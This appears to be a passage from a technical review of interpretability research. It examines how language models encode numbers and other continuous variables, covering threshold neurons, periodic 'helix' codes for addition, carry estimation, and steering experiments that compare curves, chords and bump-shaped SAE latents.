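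The bracket latents that Bassi and Tomar describe as tiling a curve are weaker evidence for bumps than that description suggests. They plot tuning curves for three latents: one for depth 0, one that rises steadily, and one that peaks at the greatest depth. Ramps with thresholds could produce all three curves from a straight line. The average vectors for depths 2 to 10 are also almost identical, which suggests that the main component mostly separates depth 0 from the rest. Probes for depth were at least 99% accurate in training but only 53–57% accurate on new examples.

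They say the geometry of brackets and columns is simple because a token's identity reveals the value. This is doubtful as a general rule, because the same bracket can occur at any depth, depending on the brackets before it.

To look for something like boundary heads, Bassi and Tomar computed a twist score for each attention head. They measured the distances between all pairs of average vectors before and after applying the head's query matrix, and defined the score as 1 minus the correlation between the two sets of distances. For indentation, the highest score in Qwen3-4B was 0.80, while no head in the Gemma models scored above 0.33. Qwen's high-scoring heads kept the indentation levels in order. For orders of magnitude, Qwen's highest score was 0.72, but the heads scrambled the order.

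This score measures distortion, so a pure rotation, which preserves all distances, would score 0. A low score therefore does not rule out a boundary head like Haiku's. The score also involves only one curve, while a boundary head aligns two.

Bassi and Tomar also replaced the three main components of a token's vector with those from a token with a different value. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the accuracy of a probe for indentation by 67 percentage points, while replacing random directions reduced it by 0.1. The components clearly carry information about indentation, but the test measured a probe's output, not the text the model would write. There were no ready-made SAEs for Qwen3-4B, so the tiling and the strongest twisting come from different models.

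### Thresholds from neurons with partial preferences

An older circuit builds a threshold without a boundary head. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) prompted GPT-2 small with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", for which valid endings are above 32. On average, the model gave valid endings 81.7 percentage points more total probability than invalid ones.

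Attention heads copy the start year to the end of the sentence, and MLP layers 8 to 11 then do most of the remaining computation. When Hanna and colleagues fed the correct start year only through this circuit and gave the rest of the model a sentence with the start year 01, the difference was still 72.7 points.

In layer 10, most of the 3,072 neurons hardly matter. Each important neuron has a fixed pattern of end years that it favours or disfavours, and its activation, which depends on the start year, scales this pattern up or down. If neuron n has activation aₙ(s) for start year s and adds gₙ(e) to the score of end year e, the layer contributes

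a₁(s)g₁(e) + a₂(s)g₂(e) + …

No single neuron can compute greater-than, because each neuron's pattern over end years has the same shape for every start year. The ten most important neurons together roughly compute it, and adding more sharpens the cut-off.

This is consistent with the mathematics of a step function. A table of 100 start years by 100 end years, with 1 for valid pairs and 0 for the rest, has full rank or close to it. But the best approximation using a sum of ten products, each a function of the start year times a function of the end year, leaves only about 2% of the table's sum of squares unexplained, mostly near the cut-off.

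For any one end year, the output is a weighted sum of the neurons' tuning curves over start years. Here the basis is part of the network itself, and each neuron has an actual outgoing weight. For the argument to hold, the tuning curves only have to complement each other and need not be bumps.

It is less clear what information these neurons use. The start years lie in order along a curve in the MLPs' inputs, but removing the dimensions that show this order changed performance very little. Removing all linearly readable information about the year from the attention heads' output lowered the difference only to 64.7 points. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism between memorisation and general arithmetic. GPT-2 also uses the circuit in some cases where it gives wrong answers, such as when it predicts later years after "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17".

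### Comparing two numbers along single directions

The input to a comparison is easier to identify in a more recent model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked this model for the larger of two numbers. The numbers lie on a curve in the residual stream, but changing the residual stream vector along a single direction was enough to change the answer.

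An attention head in layer 14 copies the first number to the position of the second and writes it along a nearly perpendicular direction. The two numbers then become coordinates in a plane:

x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂)

where f₁ and f₂ generally increase with the numbers. A straight line in this plane separates the cases y₁ > y₂ and y₁ < y₂, so one linear readout with a threshold could finish the task.

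Qwen uses more steps to compare the two numbers. Neurons in layer 14 respond to limited regions of the plane, such as where one number falls in a certain range or the two numbers are close together, and some compare the numbers only within such a region. Neurons in layer 15 combine these local results into a comparison that holds over the whole range. Disabling six neurons in each of these layers made changes in the plane much less effective at switching the answer.

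This is the clearest case so far of a network computing with local responses. The responses arise in the layer that reads the numbers, as in the earlier construction of bumps from a single direction, while the input that controls the answer has two directions. Comparing numbers doesn't mathematically require local responses. Hindupur and colleagues link them to the shape of Qwen's MLP nonlinearity, which multiplies two functions of the input and so naturally produces responses limited to a region.

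Hindupur and colleagues' test is also easier than line-breaking. Their main experiments used two-digit numbers with different first digits, so the first digits alone determined the answer. A single direction may be precise enough for that comparison but too coarse to tell 49 characters from 50. Intervening on the directions is enough to change the answer, but this doesn't show that the model depends on them, and Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that it may have other ways to solve the task.

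*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) used linear probes to estimate two numbers separately, then compared the estimates. This did no better than chance when the numbers differed by less than about 15%. Probes trained directly on which number is larger generally did better, and much better in four of seven open models. These models' activations therefore contain information about the comparison that is missing from the separate estimates, possibly because the model has already compared the numbers.

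The models' own answers also become unreliable when they compare measurements that are close in size. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. For metric lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the true ratio explained only 2% of the variance in Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences. A weighted sum of cues for only which numeral was larger and which unit was larger explained 76%. The model's behaviour here resembles a sum of a few coarse thresholds more than a precise comparison on a common scale.

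## Lookup and periodic neurons in language-model arithmetic

Line-breaking needs only shifts and comparisons, and a curve handles both well. Addition is more likely to use a lookup table. People memorize the sums of single digits, and that table has only 100 entries, few enough for a network to store each one separately. Language models contain something like this table, but they also encode numbers with periodic waves, so arithmetic lets us compare bumps and waves as building blocks.

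### Bands, stripes and points

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. They used a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but learns to reproduce the output of the MLP layers. Its 30 million latents stand in for MLP neurons, though like SAE latents they are part of a second model rather than Haiku itself.

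To see what a latent does, they gave Haiku all 10,000 problems a + b with a and b from 0 to 99. They plotted the latent's activation at the equals sign on a grid, with one axis for each number. The result is a tuning curve over two variables, and its pattern shows what the latent depends on:

- Stripes parallel to an axis mean that only one of the numbers matters. One broad stripe could mean "a is near 36", and ten thin ones "a ends in 6".
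- Diagonal bands mean that the sum matters, because a + b is constant along a diagonal. One broad band could mean "the sum is near 92", and thin lines 10 apart "the sum ends in 5".
- Isolated points or patches mean that each number has to take a particular value. If only the last digits matter, the points repeat in a regular grid.

The latents with isolated points act like entries of an addition table. Haiku's addition requires them, or something like them, as an intermediate step. As with the equality test earlier, no latent can detect "the sum is 5" in one step by adding separate signals for the two numbers and applying a threshold. A latent that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. However, a latent can detect a single combination this way, and a later weighted sum can combine the latents for all the combinations with the same answer.

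### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

For 36 + 59, Haiku works out a rough sum and an exact last digit in parallel. On the rough path, latents for adding something near 57 activate a latent for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates latents for a sum near 92. On the last-digit path, latents for a number ending in 9 lead to the lookup-table entry for 6 and 9, and from there to latents for a sum ending in 5. Together the two paths favour 95.

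The rough path can be off by 3 because numbers ending in 5 are 10 apart, so any estimate less than 5 away from the true sum is enough to identify the right one. Splitting the calculation this way also saves a great deal of storage, since a direct table for two-digit numbers would have 10,000 entries. The latents on the rough path are broad bumps, while those for last digits are narrow bumps that repeat every ten numbers.

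Suppressing latents shows that the two paths are partly independent. Without the latents for a final 6, Haiku outputs 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for a final 9 should give 92, but Haiku outputs 91, so the lookup-table metaphor is only partly accurate.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the latent for 6 and 9 also activates in text that contains no explicit sum. In a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, it helps Haiku predict the year of publication. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced this latent with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The latent for 6 and 9 also activates in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes. In (4 + 5) × 3, the latents for 4 + 5 push Haiku towards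 saying "9", but other latents detect that a multiplication follows and use the 9 to compute 27. A common basis is useful here because several later computations share the same lookup table.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their results also come from a stand-in for Haiku's MLP layers, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the same types of unit among the actual MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier called such a collection a "bag of heuristics". *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that disabling the arithmetic neurons severely damages arithmetic and leaves many other abilities comparatively unaffected.

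### Numbers on a helix

What do these neurons read? Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the code for the numbers themselves. In three models of 6 to 8 billion parameters, they approximated the activation vector for a number a by a weighted combination of

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

With a single period, this is an ordinary helix, which circles as it advances along a line. With four periods, each number has a position on four circles at once. The sine for period 2 is zero at every whole number, so the code has eight dimensions in practice.

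To test whether GPT-J, one of the three models, uses this helical code, the researchers ran it on a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's vector with either the correct number's vector or an approximation of it. They measured how much the correct answer's score rose. The true vector raised it by 8.34, the helix by 7.21, nine principal components by 6.13, and a polynomial in the first number by 3.09. The helix did worse than the principal components on three other tasks, including dividing by 5 and multiplying by 1.5, so the models probably encode more about numbers than the helix captures.

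In GPT-J, attention heads copy both numbers to the last token, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the MLP layers combine the helices for a and b. They conjecture that models use a helix rather than a straight line because it is more accurate. In their preliminary tests, GPT-J's linear component was too noisy for reliable addition.

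### Three waves that add up to a bump

The helix and Haiku's last-digit latents look like rival accounts, but waves can add up to bumps. Suppose the network holds the sum 14 as waves with periods 2, 5 and 10, and the output layer scores each candidate answer n by how well its waves match. If d is the distance between n and 14, the score is

cos(2πd/2) + cos(2πd/5) + cos(2πd/10)

| Distance d | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
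|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Period 5 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |
| Period 10 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1 |
| Total | 3 | 0.12 | 0.5 | −2.12 | 0.5 | −1 |

The total has a sharp peak at 14, and a threshold of 1 removes everything else nearby. All three waves repeat after 10 numbers, so the total has equal peaks at 4, 24, 34 and so on. A neuron with this threshold responds to numbers ending in 4, much like one of Haiku's last-digit latents. The latents and the waves can therefore describe the same code, as the latents and the curve did for the character count.

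Adding waves with longer periods distinguishes the correct peak from the others. With periods 20, 50 and 100 added at equal strength, the score is 6 at the correct answer and at most 3.5 at any other number within a range of 100. The period-100 wave alone could in principle identify the answer, but the correct number would score only 0.002 higher than its neighbours. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes the difficulty as finding the peak of a fairly flat curve. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* suggests that models also use short periods for this reason, but leaves the question open.

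### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found neurons that compute with these waves. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle, where it could have rotated August halfway round.

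Feucht and colleagues found a small subspace of the residual stream that holds the answer after layer 18. When they copied its contents from "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer February. Copying from the question about August into an addition problem made Llama answer 14 and also raised the probability of 114. They suggest that Llama never represents the hundreds place in questions about months, where the sums are small. The waves they found have periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which all divide 100, so the waves have the same values at 14 and 114.

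They then looked for MLP neurons in layer 18 that write strongly into the answer's subspace. Using a cut-off chosen by eye, they found 28, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP. These neurons fall into six groups, one for each period, and each group writes to its own plane of the residual stream. The table gives Llama's accuracy in per cent when these 28 neurons are set to zero, and when all the other neurons in that MLP are set to zero instead.

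| Task | Intact | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers 1–100 | 94.6 | 24.1 | 86.4 |
| Months, 1–12 ahead | 81.3 | 36.8 | 77.8 |
| Weekdays, 1–7 ahead | 91.8 | 40.8 | 89.8 |
| Hours, 1–24 ahead | 93.1 | 50.7 | 80.6 |

The 28 neurons therefore account for most of this layer's contribution to addition. Keeping only these neurons causes new errors mostly where both numbers are large, so the cut-off probably excluded some long-period neurons that also contribute.

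Like GPT-2's greater-than neurons, these neurons are part of the network itself, so they are stronger evidence for a basis than a family of SAE latents. Direct edits to the waves have a less clear-cut effect on the answer. To steer Llama to a chosen sum, Feucht and colleagues had to make the waves ten times their natural size, and even then the steering failed on some prompts. Other signals in the residual stream probably contribute to the answer.

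### Multiplying two waves

Llama's MLP neurons can multiply. Each has two sets of incoming weights, called gate and up, and its activation for an input vector h is

SiLU(g·h) × (u·h)

where g holds the gate weights, u holds the up weights, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. In 17 of the 28 neurons, on the task about hours, the gate mainly reads one of the two inputs and the up weights mainly read the other. One neuron's gate responds to starting hours that are multiples of 5, and its up signal to offsets such as 6 and 11 that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. On ordinary addition problems, both sets of weights read both numbers.

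Multiplication is useful because a product of waves contains the wave for the sum. If α and β are the two numbers' angles on one of the circles,

cos α cos β = ½ cos(α + β) + ½ cos(α − β)

Several neurons together can cancel the unwanted second term, which depends on the difference. Three neurons can compute the products cos(α − φ) cos(β − φ) for φ equal to 0°, 60° and 120°, each writing its output along the direction at angle 2φ in the plane for that period. Unit vectors in these three directions sum to zero, so the difference terms cancel, leaving a vector at exactly the angle α + β.

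On the circle with period 5, each step is 72°, so in the sum 6 + 8, 6 lies at 72° and 8 at 216°. The three products are −0.25, −0.89 and −0.07, and the resulting vector points to 288°. This is four steps round the circle, which matches the remainder of 4 when 14 is divided by 5.

SiLU distorts the gate's signal, but SiLU(x) − SiLU(−x) = x, so two neurons with opposite gates and opposite outgoing weights compute one product exactly. Six neurons are then enough for each period. Llama has six neurons for period 5. Feucht and colleagues show that the neurons' outputs add up to a vector pointing roughly at the correct remainder, but not that the neurons follow this scheme.

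Period 2 needs only one product, because parity has no sine component. Two neurons write in opposite directions, one for odd sums and one for even sums. When Feucht and colleagues set just these two to zero, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. Removing the parity wave from the six-wave score likewise shrinks the correct answer's lead over its neighbours from 2.94 to 0.94. If a softmax acted on these scores directly, the odds favouring the correct answer over each neighbour would fall from 19:1 to less than 3:1.

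### Sums favour waves, exceptions favour bumps

The scheme just described uses 32 neurons for all six periods. If each number from 1 to 100 had its own bump instead, a general table of sums would need 10,000 product units, one for each pair, and a table for the last digits alone would need 100. Adding a fixed number is also simpler when waves represent the numbers, because it only requires a rotation, whereas a row of bumps has to pass each bump's activation to a different bump.

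Bumps handle exceptions better than waves do. If a table has a bump for each entry, a network can change the output for one number by changing one weight. The six periods supply 11 waves, or 12 free weights with a constant, so a weighted sum of them cannot produce an arbitrary table for 100 numbers, and changing the output for one number also changes it for others. Haiku has a latent that promotes small numbers, multiples of 100 and a few others such as 360, and a handful of waves would fit that list poorly.

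A nonlinear layer can combine the advantages of waves and lookup tables. It can add with waves, then apply a threshold between 3.5 and 6 to the six-wave score, which produces a neuron that responds to only one number out of 100. The outgoing weights of many such neurons form a lookup table.

### From 14 to February

Converting sums into months is a natural candidate for such a table. Llama has to map 2 and 14 to February, 3 and 15 to March, and so on. A weighted sum of the waves is poorly suited to this because none of the six periods is 12. Over a long range of sums, waves with different periods are uncorrelated, so the readout could capture only whether the month's number is odd or even. It could do better on sums up to 24 because there are fewer values to fit.

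Feucht and colleagues did not analyse this step, but Llama's errors give mixed evidence about how it works. Llama answers every question correctly when the sum is at most 12, but only 68% when the sum is 13 to 24 and 31% when it is 25 to 36. This rapid decline fits a table learned from common cases better than a general rule for taking remainders. However, the wrong answers tend to miss the right month by a regular amount, which missing table entries would not obviously explain.

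Llama often adds correctly even when it answers a months question wrongly. For example, it gives the wrong month when asked what comes twenty months after October. But when Feucht and colleagues copied the answer's subspace into an addition problem, the output showed that Llama had correctly computed 30, the sum of 10 (for October) and 20. The addition was correct in 63% of the interventions on wrongly answered months questions.

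Todd and colleagues got a similar result when they repeated their line-breaking experiment with months questions. On sums up to 96, the original model answered 36.3% of the questions correctly. Training the model only to make its waves for the month and the offset more regular raised this to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% from training on the answers. But copying the more regular waves into the original model gave only 37.3%. Copying the activations along the 16 directions in which they had changed most recovered most of the gain. Training had therefore improved something besides the waves, possibly including the conversion into months.

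### Carrying as a threshold

Llama reads a number up to 999 as a single token. *Convergent Evolution* reports that in models trained from scratch on addition, the tokenizer determines whether waves emerge, and that with single-token numbers, the code a model learns also depends on the optimizer. A model that writes one digit at a time, starting from the left, has to compute the carry from columns it has not yet written.

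Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this with Qwen3-4B and 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then cuts it at whole numbers. Take 123 + 392 + 136. The tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the quantity flowing into the hundreds column is

14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

Rounding down gives a carry of 1. The hundreds column adds up to 5, so the first digit of the answer is 6.

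If the estimate is noisy, errors should cluster where the true value is close to a whole number. The measured error rate followed this pattern, and a model with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05 fitted it with an R² of 0.80. Under this model, errors should be extremely rare at a true value of 1.51, because the nearest whole number is almost ten standard deviations away. At 1.98, noise should push the estimate above 2 about 34% of the time, making the digit one too high.

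An intervention by Wen and colleagues supports the account. They moved final-layer activation vectors along the direction from one carry to the next. Vectors from errors near a threshold switched to the other digit after a shift of about 0.1 to 0.3, while vectors from clear cases needed a shift of about 0.5.

Recomputing each digit from two probes, one for the column's own sum and one for the carry, gave 86.7% accuracy. The carry is the less reliable of the two signals, since supplying its true value raised accuracy to 96.0%, while supplying the true column sum raised it to 90.5%.

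Handling the carry in addition does not require bumps. When three numbers are added, the carry is 0, 1 or 2, so two thresholds along a single direction are enough to determine it. A table of at most 30 entries can then combine the carry with the last digit of the column sum. Wen and colleagues mainly studied the final layer and did not locate the neurons that apply the thresholds or the table.

A model can represent last digits well and still lack the rest of the procedure for addition. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a small Llama model, fine-tuned on arithmetic, in which a linear probe could read the last digits of both inputs but recovered the last digit of the sum only 12.7% of the time. Additional training raised this to 84.8%, but the model's accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits than those in its training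 data.

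## Interventions that test how a continuous variable is read

Copying in the activations for a different character count changes where the model breaks a line of text, and silencing 28 of Llama's neurons makes it worse at addition, so later layers clearly use these variables. But swapping one natural activation vector for another changes the position along a line, the position along a curve and the pattern of bumps together, so an experimenter has to create vectors that the network rarely produces itself to tell the three codes apart.

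### Five edits and what each code predicts

The table assumes that each code has a suitable reader, which responds to distance along the line, to position on the curve, or to each bump with a separate weight.

| Edit | Single direction | Curve | Full set of bumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed vector that turns 40 into 50 | Raises any value by 10 | Raises values near 40 by about 10, fails elsewhere | Adds a 50 even if the value was 90 |
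| Move along the curve | Values change in order | Values change in order | Values change in order |
| Move along the straight chord between two distant values | Values change in order | In order on a plain circle, can jump on a curve with more bends | One value fades as the other grows |
| Silence one active bump | Shifts the value | Shifts the position and weakens the signal | Removes one contribution and leaves the rest |
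| Add two distant bumps | One combined value | One value or none on a circle, traces of both on a curve with more bends | Both values |

Moving along the curve can't distinguish the codes, because every vector on the curve occurs naturally. The fixed-vector and chord edits can rule out a single-direction code. Only the last two edits help distinguish a curve from a set of bumps, and even these two codes differ only in degree, because a curve that bends through enough dimensions has a separate direction for every value.

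Moving the vector along the chord is also a mild version of the last edit. If a single, different latent reconstructs the vector at each end, the midpoint is the sum of half of each latent's contribution.

*Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, 2026) studies how strongly each verb favours one sentence structure over another, a graded property. Moving vectors along a low-dimensional direction for this property systematically shifted the structures that language models preferred. This result is consistent with a single direction, but a short stretch of a curve would behave similarly. The same vectors also contained error signals that later processing did not use, so being able to decode a quantity from a vector doesn't show that the network uses it.

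### The chord between Monday and Thursday

Place the seven days at equal steps around a circle of radius 1. Monday and Thursday are three steps apart, and the midpoint of the chord between them lies at a distance of

cos(3 × 180°/7) = 0.22

from the centre. It points between Tuesday and Wednesday. Its dot product with each of those days is 0.20, compared with 0.05 for Monday and Thursday. The signal is weak, but it favours the days in between.

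Now add a second harmonic, a pair of coordinates that goes around twice a week. If δ is the angle between a day and the midpoint's direction on the first circle, the midpoint's dot product with that day becomes

0.22 cos δ − 0.90 cos 2δ

The dot product is 0.86 for Monday and Thursday and −0.36 for Tuesday and Wednesday. A day's dot product with itself is now 2. The answer should therefore jump from Monday to Thursday along the chord.

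Suppose the output layer converts the dot products into probabilities by multiplying them by a constant and applying a softmax. The constant for each code is set so that the unedited representation of Monday makes Monday 43 times as probable as Tuesday. The table gives the probability of each day at the midpoint.

| Day | Circle | Circle and second harmonic | Separate bump per day |
|---|---|---|---|
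| Monday, Thursday (each) | 8.8% | 41.2% | 36.2% |
| Tuesday, Wednesday (each) | 39.6% | 2.3% | 5.5% |
| Friday, Sunday (each) | 1.3% | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| Saturday | 0.6% | 0.4% | 5.5% |

A jump is evidence against both a single direction and a plain circle. But adding one harmonic to the circle, for a total of four dimensions, produces nearly the same jump as seven separate bumps.

The table includes only weekdays. At the midpoint, the best weekday's score falls from 1 to 0.20 on the circle and from 2 to 0.86 with the second harmonic. An unrelated token whose score stays the same could then score higher than every weekday.

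### Interventions on the circle alone

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024) tested the circle on its own, before anyone had compared it with a chord. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions.

One study fitted a linear probe that mapped activation vectors onto a circle, using the top five principal components of the vectors at the starting day's token. To change Monday to Friday, for example, it moved the vector to Friday's point on this circle. It also replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all prompts, so that other traces of Monday could not interfere. In early layers, this shifted the models' preference towards the new answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector did. Two dimensions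 are therefore enough to pass the starting day to the next layers, without seven separate bumps.

Engels and colleagues then placed the vector at points where no weekday lies, using radii from 0 to 2 and a hundred angles. Mistral's answer depended on the angle, which is consistent with the circle column of the table. Some natural activity also lies between the days. For example, "very late on Monday" is closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" is.

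In another test, the plane of the circle came from grouping SAE latents with similar decoder directions. Interventions in this plane at layer 8 were only slightly weaker than those with the fitted probe. The same plane also worked at layer 6, where the layer-8 probe had almost no effect. Mistral therefore uses something that the latents capture as a group. The experiment moved the vector within the plane, so it did not test whether any single latent mattered.

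### Chords and curves in Llama

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the curve with the chord directly. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as how old Bob is if Alice is 7 and he is 5 years older. For each answer, they averaged the activation vectors at the last token in layer 28, a late layer. They reduced these averages to 64 dimensions and fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve through all of them.

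They did the same for the model's output probabilities, after taking square roots so that the straight-line distance between two points measures how much the distributions differ. They then correlated path lengths in the activations with path lengths along the output curve. The last two columns below come from their steering experiments and show how far the edited outputs deviated from the output curve, summed over the path.

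| Task | Correlation along the curve | Correlation along straight lines | Straying, curve steering | Straying, chord steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. If each of the 91 ages had its own perpendicular direction, the length of the path between two ages would still be proportional to the number of years separating them, while the straight-line distance would be the same for every pair. A full set of bumps therefore predicts the same contrast.

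Wurgaft and colleagues steered the model by moving the activation vector through 50 points between two values, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Along the curve, probability passed from each value to the next in order. Along the chord, it jumped between non-neighbouring values, and near the middle an unrelated token sometimes became more likely than any single value. In the weekday demonstration in Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, steering along the chord produced tokens that were not days.

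Chord steering replaced the entire activation vector, whereas curve steering replaced only the 64 main components and kept the rest of the prompt's own vector. This may account for some of the difference in straying.

Wurgaft and colleagues also chose a natural sequence of output distributions and searched for activation vectors that would produce it, starting from the straight line. The resulting paths bent towards the activation curve. For weekdays, the curve accounted for 77% of the variation in these paths, compared with 42% for a straight-line baseline. For ages, the figures were 47% and 24%, so the outputs only partly determine the curve.

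A second kind of network, a small video model that predicts the movement of a car in a valley, gave similar results. Following the chord between two positions produced frames with a blurred or ambiguous car, while following the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill. The path-length correlations were 0.99 and 0.06. These numbers are weaker evidence than the frames, because the "output" probabilities were calculated from an activation vector's distances to points on the activation curve itself.

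### Why the jump does not reveal bumps

At layer 28, Llama does not read the weekday or the age along a single direction. If it did, the chord would have passed through the intermediate values in order. The jumps are also evidence against a plain circle at that layer. This doesn't contradict the results from Mistral, because Engels and colleagues averaged away everything outside the circle and intervened much earlier in the network.

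The experiment cannot distinguish a curve with several harmonics from a bump basis. Between neighbouring days, the fitted curve gradually shifts weight from one day's average vector to the next, which also happens when moving through a row of overlapping bumps. The curve is fitted to only seven averages, and a smooth curve can pass through seven vectors even if they are all perpendicular to one another.

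One can even predict the jump without knowing the code. Suppose the output scores are linear functions of the activation vector, ignoring normalisation and the few layers that remain. At the midpoint of the chord, each token's score is the average of its scores at the two ends. After the softmax, the probability of day j is proportional to

√(p_Mon(j) × p_Thu(j))

where p_Mon and p_Thu are the output distributions at the two ends. Suppose an unedited Monday gives Monday 90%, Tuesday 3%, and Wednesday and Thursday 0.5% each, and Thursday gives the mirror image. At the midpoint, Monday then beats Tuesday by about 5.5 to 1. If the probabilities fell off like a bell curve, the days in between would win instead. The chord measures how the model's second and third choices fall off with distance, and both codes can produce either pattern.

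*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) also studies steering at the output layer, where the vector directly determines the output distribution, and leaves the geometry of earlier layers to future work. Wurgaft and colleagues note a related limit of their experiments, which changed the model's answer rather than an intermediate quantity that later layers still have to use. The character count is an intermediate quantity of this kind.

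### Beliefs about a number

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve, a task in which the network has to represent an entire distribution. After about a hundred numbers, the mean and spread of the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the true values. With the spread fixed at 100, the activation vectors for means from 300 to 700 lay along a curve.

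The next intervention was meant to move the model's belief from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. Going halfway along the straight line from 300 to 700 gave the right mean but made the predictions much too spread out. Following a spline through the average vectors gave the right mean and kept the spread close to 100.

For two perfect bell curves with means of 300 and 700, each with a spread of 100, the square-root rule above gives a bell curve with a mean of 500 and a spread of exactly 100. An even mixture of the two would have a spread of 224. The widening therefore suggests that the model's tails are flatter than a true bell curve's, or that normalisation distorts the scores, and it does not require the model to have two separate bumps.

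Sarfati and colleagues also trained a linear probe for each of nine means. Probes for neighbouring means pointed in similar directions, and a probe that separated 300 from 350 did worse on pairs of higher means. They take this as a sign of curvature. But a threshold between 300 and 350 would also fail to separate 400 from 450 on a straight line, so the worse performance is evidence of curvature only if the threshold was adjusted for each pair.

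The probes still show that the direction used to read a value may differ from the direction in which the activations move. Steering along a single probe direction widened the spread of the predictions, while steering along a smooth path through the family of probes kept the spread steady for means between about 300 and 500.

An independent reproduction confirmed both steering results but could not match the reported accuracy of interpolated probes, even with the original code. In the reproduction, an apparent drop in dimension at the last layer disappeared with a different probe training method, so at least part of the drop comes from the probes rather than the model.

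### Silencing single latents

Silencing a latent means subtracting its activation times its decoder direction, zᵢdᵢ, from the activation vector. Such experiments often find only small effects. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), silencing one latent at the image location where it was most active hardly changed an aircraft classifier's output. Silencing it everywhere had a somewhat larger effect, but never changed the predicted class.

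Silencing a group of latents can have a much larger effect than silencing one. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) describes a task on which silencing nine latents together cut a language model's accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Silencing random groups of similarly active latents left it at 93.6% on average. The paper notes that this does not show that every latent in the group is necessary.

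Bhalla and colleagues argue that if latents tile a curve, changing one of them moves the vector off the curve instead of along it, and that this explains why steering with single latents is often ineffective or brittle. On a circle with 24 evenly spaced latents, a point midway between two decoder directions needs about 0.5 of each. Silencing one of them halves the vector's length but turns it by only 7.5 degrees. Neighbouring weekdays are 51 degrees apart, so a reader that responds to the angle would usually give the same day. With four latents, the same edit turns the vector by 45 degrees. The effect of silencing a latent therefore depends partly on how many latents the SAE has.

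Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, came closest to silencing bump-shaped latents for a continuous variable. Their transformer decodes what a mouse is seeing from recordings of its visual cortex. They inserted an SAE with 192 latents just before the final linear layer, so the modified network passes its information through the latents. Many latents responded to stripe patterns moving in a narrow range of directions. Silencing the latents tuned to one orientation impaired decoding of that orientation and barely affected decoding of the others.

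Much of this selectivity follows from the method, although it looks like what a bump basis predicts. Silencing a latent changes nothing on inputs where its activation is already zero, whatever code the network uses. The final layer also receives only the 64-dimensional reconstruction, so it can't weight all 192 latents independently.

### Unnatural and oversized edits

Any edit that could show whether later layers read a curve or bumps moves the vector to values it does not normally take. If the output then gets worse, the cause may be the loss of a particular bump, or it may be that later layers never learned to handle such a vector. A random edit of the same size is a useful control, but its direction may lie entirely outside the variable's subspace. A better control would stay within that subspace and move the vector equally far from the curve without matching any decoder direction.

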